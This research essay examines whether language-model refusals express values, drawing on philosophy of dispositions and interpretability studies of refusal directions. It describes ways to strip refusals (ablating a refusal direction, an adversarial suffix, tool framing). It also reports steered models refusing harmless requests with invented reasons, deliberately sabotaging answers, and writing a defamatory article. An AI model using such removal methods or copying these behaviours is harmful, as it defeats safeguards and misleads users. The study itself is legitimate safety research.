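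With a mimic, the response occurs without the disposition. Lewis imagines a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. A man called the Hater of Styrofoam hears the sound and tears the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, but it isn't fragile. Similarly, many AI products have separate filters that block some requests before they reach the model. The user then sees what looks like a refusal, but the model didn't produce it.

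Lewis holds that exact duplicates have the same dispositions, as long as the same laws of nature apply to both. He imagines a sorcerer who has resolved to make a particular glass unbreakable the instant anything strikes it. The glass is just like the others from its production line, and they are fragile, so it must be fragile too. The disposition to protect it belongs to the sorcerer. This principle applies literally to language models, because companies run many copies of the same weights. If one copy runs behind a filter and another does not, the two copies have the same dispositions, and the filter corresponds to the sorcerer.

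### Disposed to refuse, or disposed to comply?

A refusal mechanism is harder to classify because it is inside the model. When researchers ablate a refusal direction and the model then gives harmful answers, we can describe the original model in two ways. It may always have been disposed to comply, with the mechanism masking this as packing masks a glass's fragility. In that case, the refusals look like a restraint on a system that would otherwise help anyone with anything. Or the model may have been disposed to refuse, and the mechanism was part of what gave it that disposition, in which case the refusals belong to the model as much as anything else it does.

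*Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* (Kittle, 2015) describes a disagreement among philosophers about whether a thing can mask or fink its own dispositions. Randolph Clarke thinks it can. He imagines a strong man who acquires a condition that saps his strength whenever he touches something heavy. Until he touches it he seems strong, since his muscles are like any other strong man's, but he will never lift anything heavy. Clarke also recalls a childhood football game in which he broke free of the defenders, ran for the goal and dropped the ball. He says he was able to score, but his tendency to drop the ball got in the way.

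Sungho Choi replies that the same reasoning leads to absurd results. Aluminium has the kind of microstructure that makes metals rust, but it quickly forms a protective skin of oxide. A healthy bird is heavy enough to fall, but it can fly. If Clarke is right, it seems that aluminium is disposed to rust and healthy birds are disposed to fall out of the sky, and that other features of the metal and the birds mask these dispositions. Choi thinks it is much more sensible to say that they don't have the dispositions.

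Handfield and Bird (2007) side with Choi in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*. In their example, Joon is lactose intolerant and avoids discomfort by mixing the enzyme lactase into his drinks, while Jim's body makes lactase naturally. It is reasonable to say that Joon is still lactose intolerant and that the added enzyme masks it, but nobody would say the same of Jim and his own enzyme. By the same reasoning, a model with a working refusal mechanism of its own is not disposed to comply.

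Kittle's solution is to specify the circumstances more precisely. He describes a metallurgist who sorts metal rods by whether they are disposed to break when she drops them. In her laboratory, at 10 to 20 degrees above absolute zero, she classes some rods as disposed to break. In her kitchen, she would class the same rods as not disposed to break. Both classifications can be correct because breaking in extreme cold and breaking at room temperature are different dispositions, and a rod can have one without the other. Similarly, a bird that flies in air is probably disposed to fall in a vacuum. A model can therefore be disposed to refuse in ordinary use and to comply after someone has ablated its refusal direction.

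Two opposing dispositions conflict only if they concern the same circumstances, and even then, whether they conflict depends on how often a thing must respond to count as having each disposition. If being disposed to refuse means refusing at least 90% of the time, a model so disposed complies at most 10% of the time, which is normally too rare to count as a disposition to comply. Clarke's example works because the thresholds in football are low. Kittle suggests that a player might count as disposed to score if he succeeds on 30% of his runs, and as disposed to drop the ball if he does so on 20% of them. Similarly, a model that refused about half of all borderline requests might be disposed both to refuse and to comply, and either disposition could mask the other on a particular occasion.

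If this is right, a model's compliance after ablation doesn't show that it was disposed to comply in ordinary use. The compliance still matters in practice, because when a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with the skill can perform the ablation.

People who think that a model has good values can also misuse the idea of a mask. When a trick prompt gets a harmful answer, they may say that the model was disposed to refuse and that the prompt masked the disposition. That is sometimes fair, but many tricks work because of the model's own limitations, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku failed to recognise a request about bombs until it had spelled out the word. Handfield and Bird consider a man called Saul, who adds 187 and 23 in perfect silence, with coffee, pencils and paper, and forgets to carry. Because the cause of the error is in Saul, they deny that he has a straightforward disposition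 to follow the rule for addition. It would be inconsistent to treat a model's refusal mechanism as part of the model but its blind spots as outside interference.

### Removing part of an agent

Handfield and Bird also give an example that explains why the question about ablation is confusing. A pile of uranium is large enough to melt down. Rods that would stop the reaction hang above it, and a fail-safe mechanism drops them into the pile if radiation gets too high. The uranium by itself is disposed to melt down, but the whole system of uranium, rods and fail-safe is not. These statements are consistent because they are about different objects.

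Researchers who ablate a model's refusal mechanism learn about the dispositions of what remains, and it would be a mistake to attribute those dispositions to the whole model. If an injury destroyed someone's capacity for sympathy and they became cruel, we would say that the injury had changed them, not that they had been cruel all along.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks ablation uncovers what a model really wants, but it doesn't show that the refusals express a value. Two people might never drink, one because they have no interest in alcohol and the other because they have an implant that makes alcohol sickening. If we count the implant as part of the second person, neither is disposed to drink, but only the second may still want to. We could find out whether they do by looking at their other behavior, such as whether they search for a surgeon to remove the implant.

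We can look for similar evidence in a model. If it hinted at how to phrase a harmful request so that its refusal mechanism wouldn't activate, that would suggest the mechanism was suppressing an aim. Without such evidence, the compliance after ablation would have a more ordinary explanation. Developers train assistants to answer questions, and an assistant whose refusal mechanism has been removed will probably answer.

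### Why behaviour does not settle preferences

The mechanism is very difficult to interpret, but we can't ignore it and infer a model's preferences from its behaviour without making further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were writing about how a machine could learn what humans want, but the mathematics applies to any agent.

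"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" divides an agent into a reward function *R*, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, called the policy *π*. A planner and a reward function together fit the behaviour whenever *p*(*R*) = *π*. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that satisfies this equation.

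Suppose a model always refuses harmful requests. Here are three explanations based on the ones in the paper:

| Planner | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Refuses |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Refuses |
| Refuses whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Refuses |

In the first row, the model prefers to refuse. In the second, it prefers to answer but always acts against its preference. In the third, it has no preference. More observations would not distinguish these cases, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

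Surprisingly, the paper shows that choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists usually do with this sort of problem, doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits can be turned into the policy with very little extra code, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. The kinds of explanation in the table can all be built from the policy with a few more lines, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing both the rewards and the planner in any explanation, as in the second row, gives one that is almost exactly as simple but has the opposite preferences.

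A sensible account of a real person is probably more complicated than any of these, because it has to include all their biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what those people wanted would have to capture such details. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that the sensible account is more complicated, and they present this as a conjecture. Their results about simplicity also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which any chosen explanation is short.

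One might object that nobody would take the second row seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have got these assumptions from observation alone. We have good reasons to use these assumptions with other people, who are built much as we are, but it is less clear which of the assumptions apply to a language model.

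The choice between the rows would matter if the model changed, even though they all predict the same refusals from the current one. Suppose developers trained the next version to be better at achieving its aims, and its preferences carried over. The model in the first row would keep refusing, but the model in the second row would start to answer.

### How much looking inside helps

Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a case in which looking inside an agent could settle what it prefers. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which beats almost anything Bob could have. But Bob has been playing confidently, as if he had the one hand that beats hers. Alice calls his bet. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from her cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, hopes to flatter him by letting him win a lot of money, and has concluded from his confidence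 that he will. The two explanations give her opposite preferences about who wins the hand.

If we could read the program Alice was running, we could tell which explanation was right. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. But this works only if the variables in the program mean what their names suggest. A variable called "chance of winning" might track something else. The parts of a language model come without labels, so researchers have to name them. When they call a direction "harmfulness" or "refusal", the name is a hypothesis they need to test.

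Smith and colleagues describe a related difficulty with what they call the intentional triad of beliefs, desires and actions. If we know two of the three, we can often work out the third. We can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, so we can infer what it believes from what it does. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its beliefs and its desires, and its actions alone are not enough to work out either.

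One example from Smith and colleagues involves refusal. Another group, in an earlier version of their work, gave the model a multiple-choice question about viruses. They told it that a correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon and a wrong answer would make the project fail, and they instructed it to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, often gave a wrong answer, but it often went on to tell the user that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the project. That admission would be odd if the model were deceiving the user to prevent harm. Smith and colleagues think it more likely that the model was torn between refusing and following the instruction to give one letter, and that the wrong answer was a compromise. They also mention that it may have been trying to deceive the user but been unable to keep quiet about it.

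Finding a refusal mechanism adds little to the triad of belief, desire and action, because it shows how the model produces an action we had already observed. A harmfulness direction would be more useful because it could be evidence of what the model believes. Even then, several desires would fit that belief and the action, as they did when the model refused to tell the nurse what dose would be lethal.

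Smith and colleagues recommend separating the two explanations by changing what the model believes, as the nurse did. They compare this to testing a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, the second explanation becomes more likely. This test is harder to run on a model, because the model may respond to a prompt meant to change its beliefs by playing a role. When the researchers told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was so hard to persuade otherwise that they concluded its belief about what it was had probably changed. In more obviously artificial scenarios, it stopped playing along as soon as they told it to.

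Knowledge of internals can still help to choose between explanations when a finding is more likely under one explanation than under the others. Smith and colleagues cite a case in which researchers found evidence that a simple mechanism triggered an apparently complex behaviour. If researchers found something similar about refusal, for example that the mechanism responds to a list of alarming words regardless of the rest of the request, that would count strongly against the idea that the model cares about harm.

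### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a model reliably refuses harmful requests for one of three reasons, which we consider equally likely. It may care about people not being harmed, it may have learned a rule against certain requests, or it may expect disapproval if it complies.

Suppose researchers now look for a refusal mechanism and find one. This was very likely under any of the explanations, since something in the model has to produce the refusals. We set the probability of finding one at 0.95 if the model cares, 0.95 if it has learned a rule, and 0.90 if it expects disapproval, because predicting people's reactions might involve a more scattered computation that is slightly harder to locate. To update the probabilities of the explanations, we multiply each starting probability by the probability of the finding and rescale the results to add up to 1. The starting probabilities are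 equal, so this amounts to dividing each of the three numbers by their sum, 2.80.

Suppose that instead of looking for a mechanism, the researchers ask the model to format a spreadsheet, and it warns them about a dangerous dose that nobody asked it to check. Let the probability of this warning be 0.8 if the model cares, 0.2 if it has only learned a rule about requests, and 0.3 if it expects disapproval, because it might hope that a warning would please someone. These add up to 1.3, which is possible because each probability assumes a different explanation of the model's behavior.

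| Explanation | Starting probability | After finding the mechanism | After the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about harm | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Learned a rule | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Expects disapproval | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

Finding the mechanism barely changes the probability that the model cares. The warning nearly doubles that probability but still leaves a 38% chance that the model does not care, so a single warning is not enough to rely on.

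The calculation doesn't show that behaviour is always better evidence than internals. Suppose researchers found that the refusal mechanism took its input from a part of the model that estimates whether a person will get hurt, and that the same part also shaped the model's advice. If the probability of that finding were 0.7 under the first explanation, 0.1 under the second and 0.2 under the third, the probability that the model cares would rise to 0.70. The researchers would first have to show that the part does estimate whether people will get hurt, which is the same problem as with the names in Alice's program.

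The figure of 0.8 also depends on an assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say we can't avoid, namely that a model that cares about people will usually act as a caring person would. A model might care and still say nothing about the dose because it was trained to do only what the user asked. Anyone who thought this likely would have to lower the figure, and the missing warning would then be weaker evidence about whether the model cared.

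## What changing the refusal mechanism shows

The best evidence that a structure inside a model causes refusal comes from changing the structure and checking whether the model still refuses. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues did this with 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

The researchers compared each model's average internal activations on 128 harmful requests with its averages on 128 harmless ones, at many points in its computation. Each difference between the two averages gave a candidate direction. They kept the one that best controlled refusal in preliminary trials without changing much else, then tested it on 100 new harmful requests and 100 harmless ones.

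Removing the direction made the models refuse harmful requests far less often. Llama-3 8B's refusal rate on these requests fell from 95% to 1%. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests that they would normally answer.

The researchers counted a response as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Because this measure is crude, they also had another model judge whether each response was safe. For Llama-3 8B, the share of safe responses fell from 97% to 15% after the change. The altered model could still write out a standard refusal when a user asked it to repeat one, so the change did more than block the stock phrases.

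### What "necessary and sufficient" meant

Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal. They call it necessary because removing it disabled refusal, and sufficient because adding it caused refusal even of harmless requests. These are claims about what happened in their tests. In logic, "necessary" would mean that the model never refuses without the direction, which is a much stronger claim.

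The first test rules out little. Unplugging a lamp makes it go dark, so the plug is necessary for the light, but so are the bulb and the circuit breaker. Sufficiency is limited too, because plugging in the lamp lights it only if everything else works. Likewise, adding a refusal direction produces a refusal only because later layers turn it into words.

The researchers also selected the direction for its control over refusal, so the fact that it controls refusal says little about what it represents.

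Later work supports the mediation claim in newer models. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports that in eight models, a larger dose of the model's own refusal direction changed refusal more than a smaller dose. Random directions of the same size had almost no effect, so the effect depends on which direction is used, though the refusal direction may not be the only one that works.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) concludes more cautiously that such a direction marks where a model records its commitment to refuse, and that the computation behind the commitment happens earlier. Suppressing refusals on questions the models had got wrong did not make the models answer correctly. If a model weighs harm to people at all, it probably does so in the earlier computation.

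### Refusing to discuss yoga

One of the harmless requests was to list three benefits of yoga for physical health. Gemma 7B normally listed flexibility, strength and relief from back pain. When Arditi and colleagues added the direction, it generated a refusal stating that such information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful", that yoga poses can strain the body, and that nobody should attempt them without proper guidance.

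The same model refused to list present continuous verbs on the grounds that this would be illegal and unethical. It also refused to write an essay on lowering the voting age, adding that voting should not be encouraged.

In these cases we know that the direction the researchers added caused the refusals, because the model had answered the same requests before they added it and nothing else had changed. The model's explanations don't mention the direction, and instead give reasons that sound like those for an ordinary refusal.

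One explanation comes from a commenter on the blog post *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, who thinks that a model first decides to refuse, begins with words like "I'm sorry", and only then writes a justification. If so, Gemma mentioned strained bodies only to complete a refusal it had already started.

Alternatively, the direction may represent something like "this request is dangerous", a possibility that Arditi and colleagues allow. Adding it would then make the model represent a harmless request as dangerous, and the model's response would accurately reflect that representation. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes a comparable case, in which changing a model's activations made its written reasoning confidently misstate what the user had asked.

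An intervention can produce a behaviour with or without the state that normally accompanies it. According to *Affect before diagnosis*, electrically stimulating a small region deep in the brain has made some patients with Parkinson's disease laugh and others cry. The patients who laughed reported real mirth, but those who cried did not feel sad. Doctors could find this out by asking the patients, but Gemma's answer would only be more text of the kind we are trying to interpret.

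Researchers can learn more by varying what they add. In the blog post, researchers asked Gemma 2 2B for a strategy for hugging someone, which it normally provides. When they strengthened a learned feature for sexual content early in the computation, the model refused and said it could not generate sexually explicit material. When they strengthened a feature for domination, it refused and said that hugging someone without consent is assault. The stated reason matched the cause in both cases, which suggests that stated reasons can carry information about why a model refuses.

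The match was worse when they added the refusal direction itself. When asked how to get a client to pay for a service, the model refused, then pointed out that charging for a service is "a legitimate business practice". This looks much more like a refusal that came first, with an explanation added afterward. The researchers wrote only three prompts, all chosen to be close to the border between answering and refusing, so we can't tell how common either pattern is.

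Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, changed the reason a model gave for refusing. They asked Gemma 2 9B to reveal things like its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. It normally refused or deflected these requests by talking about being an AI. When they added a direction for harmful requests, the model usually still refused, but its use of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same size, the rate was between 1.13 and 2.16. They tested only ten prompts, but the change appeared in all of them.

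We therefore can't infer why a model refused from the reason it gives, because it can give different reasons for the same decision on the same request. The reasons given in ordinary refusals may still be true. When a user asks for help with a bomb, the request is dangerous, and the model's recognition of that danger could cause both the refusal and the explanation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model explains itself through a further computation, which may or may not draw on whatever caused the decision. The transcript looks the same either way, so researchers have to trace the computation to find out.

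Gemma had no obvious way of knowing that someone had altered its activations, so the yoga test was arguably unfair. But models also hide or miss causes that are written in front of them. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted arguments into models' own reasoning, for instance a reason to leave Einstein off a list. When asked about the omission, some models gave a different explanation.

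People also invent reasons for their preferences. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites a 1977 paper by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who found that healthy people explained their preferences with plausible reasons that had not influenced them. Those people still had preferences. If Gemma invents reasons, those reasons are poor evidence about its values, but the invention isn't evidence that it has no values.

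Arditi and colleagues also asked Llama-3 8B, with the refusal direction removed, which of five requests it would accept. It gave the same answers as the original model, saying it would reject three of the requests, including one for instructions for making a firebomb. It said it would reject that one because it was "a factual question". The model still described a refusal policy that it no longer followed. This is a single example, but it is a reason not to treat a model's answers about what it would refuse as evidence for the disposition claim.

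### Several directions instead of one

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, show that more than one direction mediates refusal, although the title of the 2024 paper refers to a single direction. They found these directions with an automated search rather than by comparing averages. Adding more of a direction had to make refusal more likely, and removing it had to stop refusals without changing the model's answers to harmless requests.

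The researchers found regions of directions that passed, which they call concept cones. Suppose a model's activations have just two numbers, and the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) each control refusal. If they form a cone, then (0.6, 0.8) also controls refusal, and so does any other mixture that doesn't use a negative amount of either. They found cones with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

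Many directions could still reflect the same mechanism. The obvious check is whether two directions are at right angles, because removing one then leaves the measurement along the other unchanged. In the example above, removing (1, 0) from the activation (5, 3) gives (0, 3), where the measurement along (0, 1) is still 3.

This holds only at the layer where the removal happens. Later layers combine the numbers in complicated ways, and Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction weakened another at right angles to it in later layers. They therefore set a stricter standard, representational independence, which two directions meet if removing either one leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer.

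Several directions came close to meeting this standard while still controlling refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them at once reduced refusals further, as we would expect if they belonged to different mechanisms. The researchers caution that their search aimed for the same responses each time, so it may have missed mechanisms that work differently. They also can't rule out undiscovered regions.

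These results show that refusal isn't controlled by a single switch, but they don't undermine the original experiments. Removing the 2024 direction does stop most refusals.

The search also showed that the original direction affects more than refusal. Removing that direction from Gemma 2 9B lowered the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the direction found by the search lowered it only to 56.7. The original direction is a difference between averages, so it reflects everything that distinguishes the two sets of requests, some of which may have little to do with refusing.

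### Eleven kinds of refusal

All these experiments focused on harmful requests, but models also refuse requests for many other reasons. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) collected requests in 11 categories for *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*. Some were unsafe, such as requests for hate speech or help with a crime. Others were incomplete, impossible for a text-based program to fulfill, or addressed to the model as if it were human. One category contained harmless requests that sound dangerous.

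They computed a direction for each category in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Directions for different categories typically scored 0.4 to 0.6, while repeated estimates for the same category usually scored above 0.95. The differences between categories are therefore not just noise.

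When the researchers added these directions, however, nearly all of them had the same effect on whether the model refused. They used 100 requests that the model should refuse and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unaltered model refused half of each. Here are some of the results for Gemma 2 9B, with the reason it most often gave in a separate test on 25 harmful requests:

| Source of the direction | Refused, should refuse | Refused, should answer | Most common reason |
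|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that treat the model as human | 100% | 97% | It lacks the ability (100%) |
| Incomplete requests | 92% | 94% | The request is unclear (76%) |
| Hate speech | 100% | 100% | Harmful or unethical (72%) |
| Unqualified professional advice | 100% | 100% | Harmful or unethical (100%) |

At these doses the model refused almost everything, which could hide differences between the directions. But Joad and colleagues tried weaker doses and found much the same trade-off, with refusals of harmless requests rising alongside refusals of harmful ones. There were exceptions, such as the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen 7B, which barely changed the refusal rate.

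Some of these directions could still represent harm despite the trade-off. The researchers added the same amount to every request, which would push harmless requests towards refusal even if the direction were a perfect measure of danger. But a direction's ability to control refusal doesn't show what it represents. A direction derived from incomplete requests, which has no obvious connection with harm, made Gemma refuse almost as reliably as one derived from hate speech.

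The last column of the table is another reason to be careful with the explanations models give for refusing. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered with one of the non-safety directions replied that it was a text-based AI without a body. That is true, but it is a strange reason to refuse to help with theft. The pattern was less consistent in Llama-3 8B, where even the direction for requests that treat the model as human most often led to refusals on safety grounds.

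When Joad and colleagues removed a direction derived from safety refusals, the models mostly stopped refusing on safety grounds, but they still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, impossible or otherwise unsuitable for reasons unrelated to safety. This showed a difference that adding directions had not. Adding the direction was enough to cause refusal in general, but the direction was necessary only for some kinds of refusal.

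Joad and colleagues explain this with a core of learned features that many kinds of refusal share, plus more specialised features that affect the wording and the subject. Khindkar and Povarova think the model uses separate circuits for harmful requests and questions about itself, because changes at different layers affected the two kinds of refusal differently. They had only 10 to 20 test prompts in each category, so the shared core currently has better support. The two views are compatible if the separate circuits join near the end.

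### Why a successful intervention does not single out one explanation

Even if researchers could control refusal perfectly, they might still be wrong about how the model produces it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one to compute "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to do this:

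| Inputs A, B | Method 1: at least one is 1 | Method 1: both are 1 | Method 2: only A is 1 | Method 2: only B is 1 | Output of either method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first method gives 1 if at least one input is 1 and they are not both 1. The second gives 1 if either of its checks succeeds. Both methods always give the same output, so only the steps in between could show which one a network uses.

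The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers found 85 parts of it that could each compute the function perfectly without the rest. On average, each part had about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps, for a total of more than 45,000.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two possible methods and looking for places where the network might carry them out. To test a match, they changed an intermediate step in the method, made the corresponding change inside the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each method. So experiments that intervene on a network's internals can succeed completely without narrowing the possible explanations to one.

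Larger networks had more explanations. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may be different because they are far larger and learn from far richer data. But they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why it would.

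*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives a reason to think that changing a model's refusals by adding a direction to its activations doesn't show that this is the "real" refusal direction. Suppose an activation has three numbers, and the later layers respond only to the sum of the first two. Adding (4, 0, 0), (0, 4, 0) or (2, 2, 9) would then have the same effect, because each raises that sum by 4. The model's behaviour couldn't show which of the three was the "real" direction. Real models are more complicated, but the argument holds approximately for small changes whenever later layers ignore part of an activation.

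The experiments covered five traits, such as formality and politeness, in two language models. Adding a random direction at right angles to the steering direction made little difference to the results. In one comparison, directions obtained by two methods pointed more against each other than together, yet had almost the same effect on how positive the text sounded. Opposed directions should have opposite effects, so the similarity may only mean that neither did very much. The traits also did not include refusal, where random directions clearly do worse than the refusal direction.

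Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic response that an explanation can be good enough if it lets people predict and control a system, even if other explanations would do equally well. This is reasonable for someone who only wants to turn refusal up or down, but it is less helpful for the content claim. "This direction carries an estimate of harm" and "this direction carries a decision to decline" both predict what happens when researchers add or remove the direction, but they differ on what happens when the model recognises a request as harmful and answers anyway. For this reason, researchers later looked for a separate harmfulness direction.

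### The argument from easy removal

Some people take the ease of removing refusals as proof that the model never cared about harm. Each activation in Qwen 2.5 14B has 5,120 numbers, so a single direction is a very small part of what the model represents. It seems implausible that a value could fit in so little space or disappear so easily.

But small injuries can destroy human capacities too. A stroke that damages a small area of the brain can leave a fluent speaker unable to form a sentence, and nobody would conclude from this that she hadn't meant what she said before.

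How easily something can be removed shows how fragile it is, not how sincere it is. A recent convert may hold a faith sincerely and still lose it within a month. A foreign accent expresses no value, yet it can last a lifetime despite lessons to remove it.

Fragility does matter for the disposition claim. Arditi and colleagues found a string of nonsense text that, when added to the end of harmful requests, made Qwen 1.8B comply with many of them. The string reduced activation along the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request, while random strings of the same length left it high. Any user can type a string, so this weakness is part of how the model behaves in ordinary use, unlike its behavior after a researcher edits its activations. The test covered one string on one small model, but it shows that a working refusal mechanism doesn't guarantee refusal.

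A better version of the argument is based on how the model behaves after the removal. A person who cared about a victim but had lost the ability to say no would probably still hesitate, add a warning or try to change the subject. The researchers removed Llama-3 8B's refusal direction and asked it for an article falsely claiming that a US president was addicted to heroin. It wrote a sensational exposé with invented insiders, and the published extract shows no reluctance. This is some evidence that no concern for the victim elsewhere in the model was affecting what it wrote.

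But the model's hesitation and warnings might depend on the same direction as its refusals, in which case removing the direction would remove all three. A direction with such broad effects would look more like part of a value than one that affected refusals alone. Researchers could test this by removing the direction and giving the model tasks in which nobody asks for anything harmful, such as the spreadsheet with the dangerous dose. If the model usually warns people about the dose but stops after the removal, the direction does more than trigger refusals. If the warnings continue, any concern behind them doesn't depend on that direction.

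The usual tests after an ablation cover school subjects, science questions and arithmetic, and most scores barely change. This shows that the model is still competent, but the tests don't measure whether it would still warn anyone.

Refusals that were hard to remove would not prove that a model cared, either. Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent refusal directions, which suggests that refusal relies on more than one mechanism and may be harder to eliminate completely than the 2024 results implied. A company could make a model's refusals even harder to remove, but no more sincere, by training several unrelated mechanisms to block the same list of topics.

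## When recognising harm and refusing come apart

Researchers can make a model refuse or comply without learning whether it recognised the request as harmful. To find out, they need to measure recognition separately from the decision. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by comparing two places in the prompt.

### Two places in the prompt

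Chat software adds a few tokens after the user's words, such as a marker that closes the user's turn, and the model processes these before it replies. Zhao and colleagues noticed that models refused far fewer harmful requests without these tokens. The requests were the same, so part of the decision to refuse seemed to happen after the user's last word.

They therefore looked at activations in two places: the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt. The models came from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. Harmful requests that a model refused formed one reference group, and harmless requests that it answered formed another. The researchers then took the requests the model had got wrong and checked which group each kind resembled more:

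| Type of mistake | Closer group at the end of the instruction | Closer group at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers a harmful request | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| The model refuses a harmless request | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

Activations at the end of the instruction cluster by whether the request is harmful, while those at the end of the prompt cluster by whether the model is about to refuse or comply. So a model can refuse a request it represents as harmless or comply with one it represents as harmful.

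This gives some support to the content claim, though for a different structure from the refusal direction. Many of the harmless requests that models refuse probably contain alarming words. If the activations at the end of the instruction tracked only those words, they should have been similar for these requests and for harmful ones, but they weren't. This doesn't settle whether the activations track anything moral.

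Zhao and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the second column. The activations there might still represent harmfulness, but the model misclassifies these requests by the end of the prompt.

### Asking the model about cakes and bombs

To test this, the researchers computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers couldn't distinguish the two directions by refusals alone. They needed a question that a model would answer agreeably if it recognised harm.

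They told the model what a user wanted and asked whether the request could cause harm. It had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Zhao and colleagues give these examples:

| The user wants to make | Normal answer | Change to the activations | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cake | No | Add the harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| A cake | No | Add the refusal direction | No |
| A bomb | Certainly | Subtract the harmfulness direction | No |
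| A bomb | Certainly | Add the refusal direction | No |

The harmfulness direction can produce "Certainly" and can also make the model refuse ordinary requests. These results are hard to explain unless the direction affects the model's judgement, because only encouraging refusing words or only encouraging agreeable ones wouldn't produce both.

Zhao and colleagues also conclude that adding the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged, because the model still answers that the cake is harmless. The last row makes this less certain, because there the direction changed the answer to "No", which literally means that making a bomb couldn't cause harm. More likely, the direction pushes the model towards words like "No" whatever the question, in which case it would have answered "No" about the cake even if its judgement had changed. The test does show that the refusal direction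 isn't just a second way to make requests seem harmful.

Real outputs can also be less clear-cut than the table. In a comment on the post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a co-author says that a steered model may ignore the question and decline to answer.

If Gemma works like the models here, its refusal to discuss yoga probably came first and the stated dangers afterwards.

Zhao and colleagues call the representation of harm a "belief". The name suits it better than it would suit something a probe merely detects, because changing the representation changes both the model's answers about harm and whether it refuses. The representation also barely changed when the researchers retrained models to accept harmful instructions. They used it to build a filter for unsafe requests that performed about as well as Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained for that job.

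### The same request with tools available

Many models now act through tools, which are functions that send an email, delete a file or transfer money when the model calls them. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open models the same harmful tasks with and without tools. Here are the refusal rates for four of them:

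| Model | Conversation only | Tools visible, told to reply in prose | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 40% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 73% | 30% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94% | 85% | 78% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 83% | 79% |

Refusals fell in all eight models, and much of the drop came as soon as the tools were visible, before anyone had told the model to use them.

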